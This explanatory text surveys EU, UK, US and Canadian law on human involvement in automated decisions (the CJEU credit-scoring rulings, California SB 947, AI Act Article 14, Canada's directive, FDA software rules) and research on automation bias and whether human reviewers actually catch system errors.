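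The court held that the score itself was a decision, reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. The calculation was automated, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, Article 22 prohibits the agency from producing it unless an exception applies.

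The CJEU was concerned that the borrower would otherwise be unable to get an explanation from anyone. The agency would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The bank had formal authority over the loan, but the court found that the agency held much of the real authority.

An analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders use it. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and advice at another, and the agency may not know which.

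Courts will also need a way to measure how much people rely on a system. The rate at which people agree with it is a poor measure, because they might have reached the same answer alone. An insurer accused of automating its refusals would have better evidence if it had recorded its claims officer's decisions on a sample of claims before she saw the system's decisions.

The CJEU ruled on credit scores again in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret,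 it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a case brought by four Uber drivers whose accounts the company deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

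The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EU governments' first compromise text left Article 22 unchanged.

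EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists no change to Article 22. The European Parliament was still working on its own position in mid-November, so the Commission's version could return in the negotiations.

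### What counts as human involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with rules that have applied since February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The rules allow most automated decisions that significantly affect a person, as long as the organisation informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

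This makes the legal test matter much less to a British insurer. If the officer signs refusals without reading the files, her involvement is probably not meaningful. But the insurer may still refuse the claims automatically if it gives householders the safeguards, so it has less reason than an EU insurer to pretend that she decides.

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more precisely. Its rules on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology have until January 2027 to comply. A technology falls outside the rules if a human reviewer does three things:

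- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Otherwise, people can generally opt out of the technology for significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. In many cases, a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the result. An earlier draft included insurance, but the regulator removed it, so the rules would not apply to the householder's water-damage claim.

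The California test is clearer than the word "meaningful", and an officer who signs unread files would fail it. But the test covers only what reviewers do, so they can pass it and still review badly. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment could interpret the output, examine the evidence and reject the advice, yet most of them didn't notice when the system's performance collapsed.

A separate California law, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a predecessor the year before as overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which takes effect on 1 July 2027.

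Employers may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely *primarily* on its output, they must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. They can't use the output if they can't corroborate it, or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. They must give the worker written notice that they relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the output. The worker can ask for a description of the data used.

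The reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner fails for 40 minutes and the system reports that he stopped working. A manager who opens the scanner log will find the same gap and corroborate the report. She has only the evidence the system had, so she might notice that the system misread the log but not that the log is wrong. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". The final text allows the reviewer to interview witnesses but doesn't require it.

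The law doesn't define "primarily" either. An employer might say that the system's score was one of five factors and skip both the corroboration and the notice. In a legal dispute, once someone shows that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is a strong provision for workers who know a system was involved, but a worker who never receives a notice may not find out. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law.

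The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which member states have until December 2026 to write into national law, goes further for people such as delivery riders and drivers. A human must take any decision to suspend or terminate their accounts. Platforms must also give the staff who oversee automated systems the competence, training and authority to override them, and may not punish them for doing so. That protection matters because a reviewer whose manager counts overrides has a reason to agree with the system, even if she has formal authority to override it.

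### Duties on the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design *high-risk* AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants and pricing life and health insurance, but not assessing claims for damaged floors.

Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, which the Act describes as the possible tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

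These duties do not apply yet. They start in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery and medical devices. An amendment already in force moved them to these dates, as Clubic's *EDRi : « On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les règles »* (2026) reports.

The Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute, but it requires only that overseers can stay aware of it. Awareness may do little to reduce the bias. When Dzindolet and colleagues explained to students why an aid might err, the students relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the provision puts too much of the responsibility on providers, because the bias also depends on the workplace where people use the system.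 A provider that warns about the bias still can't stop an insurer from giving its officer two hundred files a day. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's accompanying technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

Article 14 has one stricter rule, for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. The second check may catch few of the first reviewer's mistakes, because false matches usually involve people who look alike, and a photograph that fools one reviewer will often fool the other. Suppose each reviewer accepts 30% of false matches. Both would accept 9% if their errors were unrelated, but the true figure could be close to 30%.

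### Authority that depends on harm or on checking

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them, so the rules still apply when an official signs the decision. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the project to one of four levels according to how serious, lasting and reversible its effects are likely to be. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

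The score depends partly on the safeguards the department describes. A project that scores 58% of the maximum for impact is at Level III. If the department's answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the questionnaire reduces the impact score by 15%, which moves the project to Level II. The system could then decide alone, although wrong decisions would affect people in the same way.

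Giving officials more authority over a decision as its potential harm increases prevents errors only if they are better than the system at the high-impact task. A department may also want an official to decide so that someone can answer for the decision.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they aren't meant to rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption.

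The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which revised its guidance on such software in January 2026, expects developers to explain the software's logic, data and validation in terms users understand. Doctors also need time for the review, so the condition is hard to meet for software that supports urgent decisions.

This rule ties authority to whether doctors can check a recommendation, which affects reliance because people check more when checking is easy. However, doctors who can check a recommendation may not do so. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants never opened a source link, although it took one click. A doctor with ten minutes per patient may treat an explained recommendation much as she would an unexplained one. The exemption could then remove regulatory scrutiny from software that doctors in practice rely on primarily.

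Bank supervisors have focused more on the model than on the person relying on it. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on *model risk*, the possible harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. They told banks to validate models before use, compare predictions with real outcomes and examine the most important models most rigorously. They also required "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who can find a model's flaws, have an incentive to look for them and have enough influence to get them fixed.

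The guidance required banks to record when staff rejected or changed a model's output, and to track how those decisions turned out. If overrides consistently improved on the model, the bank probably needed to fix the model. An insurer that did the same would learn whether its officer's overrides help, and on which kinds of claim. It would still need to audit some of the recommendations she accepted, because a record of overrides leaves out the errors she never noticed.

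### Can people do what the rules require?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require the human's contribution to be meaningful. After reviewing the experimental evidence, Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. They defer to wrong advice and override correct advice, often in ways that add new biases.

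He also argues that oversight policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. A government can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that officials make the final decision, and then blame those officials when something goes wrong. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing, even though it came from a secret commercial algorithm that they could not inspect. The court relied on judges to use the score cautiously, ruling that it must not be the determining factor and that reports must carry written warnings about its limits.

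Spatola summarises a related argument by Hannah Ruschemeier and Lukas Hondrich. They think the legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a human formally controls.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares a person blamed for an automated system's failure to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the system and the companies behind it. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, she adds that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

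A person who monitors an automated system can be convicted after a fatal crash even when the design of the job was also at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but charged the safety driver, who had been watching a show on her phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that develops in people who monitor automation.

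Accuracy is only one ground for requiring a human decision. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several other roles for a person. These include giving reasons for a decision, treating the people affected with dignity, accepting responsibility and slowing the process down. The philosophical objections to rule by experts support some of these roles. A householder can tell an official something the form had no space for, and a court can question the official under oath.

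This is a good reason to think human deciders are still useful when a system is accurate. But it supports giving people a real opportunity to contest a decision much more than it supports requiring an officer to sign every file. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims a year and its officers have ten minutes to review each one. If they reviewed only the 5% that householders contested, they could spend 200 minutes on each claim in the same total time, enough to phone the plumber and write a proper explanation. However, people who don't know they can appeal, or who lack the time or confidence, would get no human review, and mistaken payments would also go unreviewed.

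The defence also depends on the role the law gives the human. If the officer can't explain a refusal or change it, she provides neither accountability nor a fair hearing, and Elish's description fits her well. If lawmakers value human deciders for these reasons, the law should test whether people who contest decisions get an answer and, when they are right, a different outcome.

### Who has to show that oversight works?

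Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before a government agency could use an algorithm in a decision, it would have to justify using one there at all and show empirically that its proposed human oversight can work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One objection to Green's proposal is that existing human decisions don't have to pass such a test. If officials working alone make more mistakes than they would with an imperfect system, delaying the system until the agency has good evidence lets those mistakes continue. A small trial could limit the delay and supply the evidence. Green's proposal is most persuasive when the agency justifies the system by claiming that a human will catch its errors, because the agency can test that claim.

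None of the data protection rules described above requires such a test. SB 947 requires employers to prove that a human corroborated the output, but not that their reviewers can recognise a wrong one. An employer could satisfy a court with records showing that managers corroborated every recommendation, but the records would look the same if nobody had checked. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems and document the oversight measures they consider necessary, but Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer should catch. Canada's directive requires departments to test their systems and monitor the outcomes, which might reveal poor oversight, but it doesn't require them to compare decisions made with and without the official.

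The bank guidance came closer, since tracking overrides shows whether human intervention improves on the model. The most direct evidence comes from medical devices. For software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the FDA often expects a *reader study*, in which doctors interpret the same images with and without the software. This measures how well doctors decide with the software instead of assuming that they will correct it. However, if software qualifies for the exemption for reviewable advice, its developer can sell it to doctors without showing the FDA how they perform with it.

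Developers usually conduct reader studies before the software goes on sale, with doctors who know that researchers are scoring them. So the studies can't show how closely a doctor will examine a scan after a year in which the software has nearly always been right.
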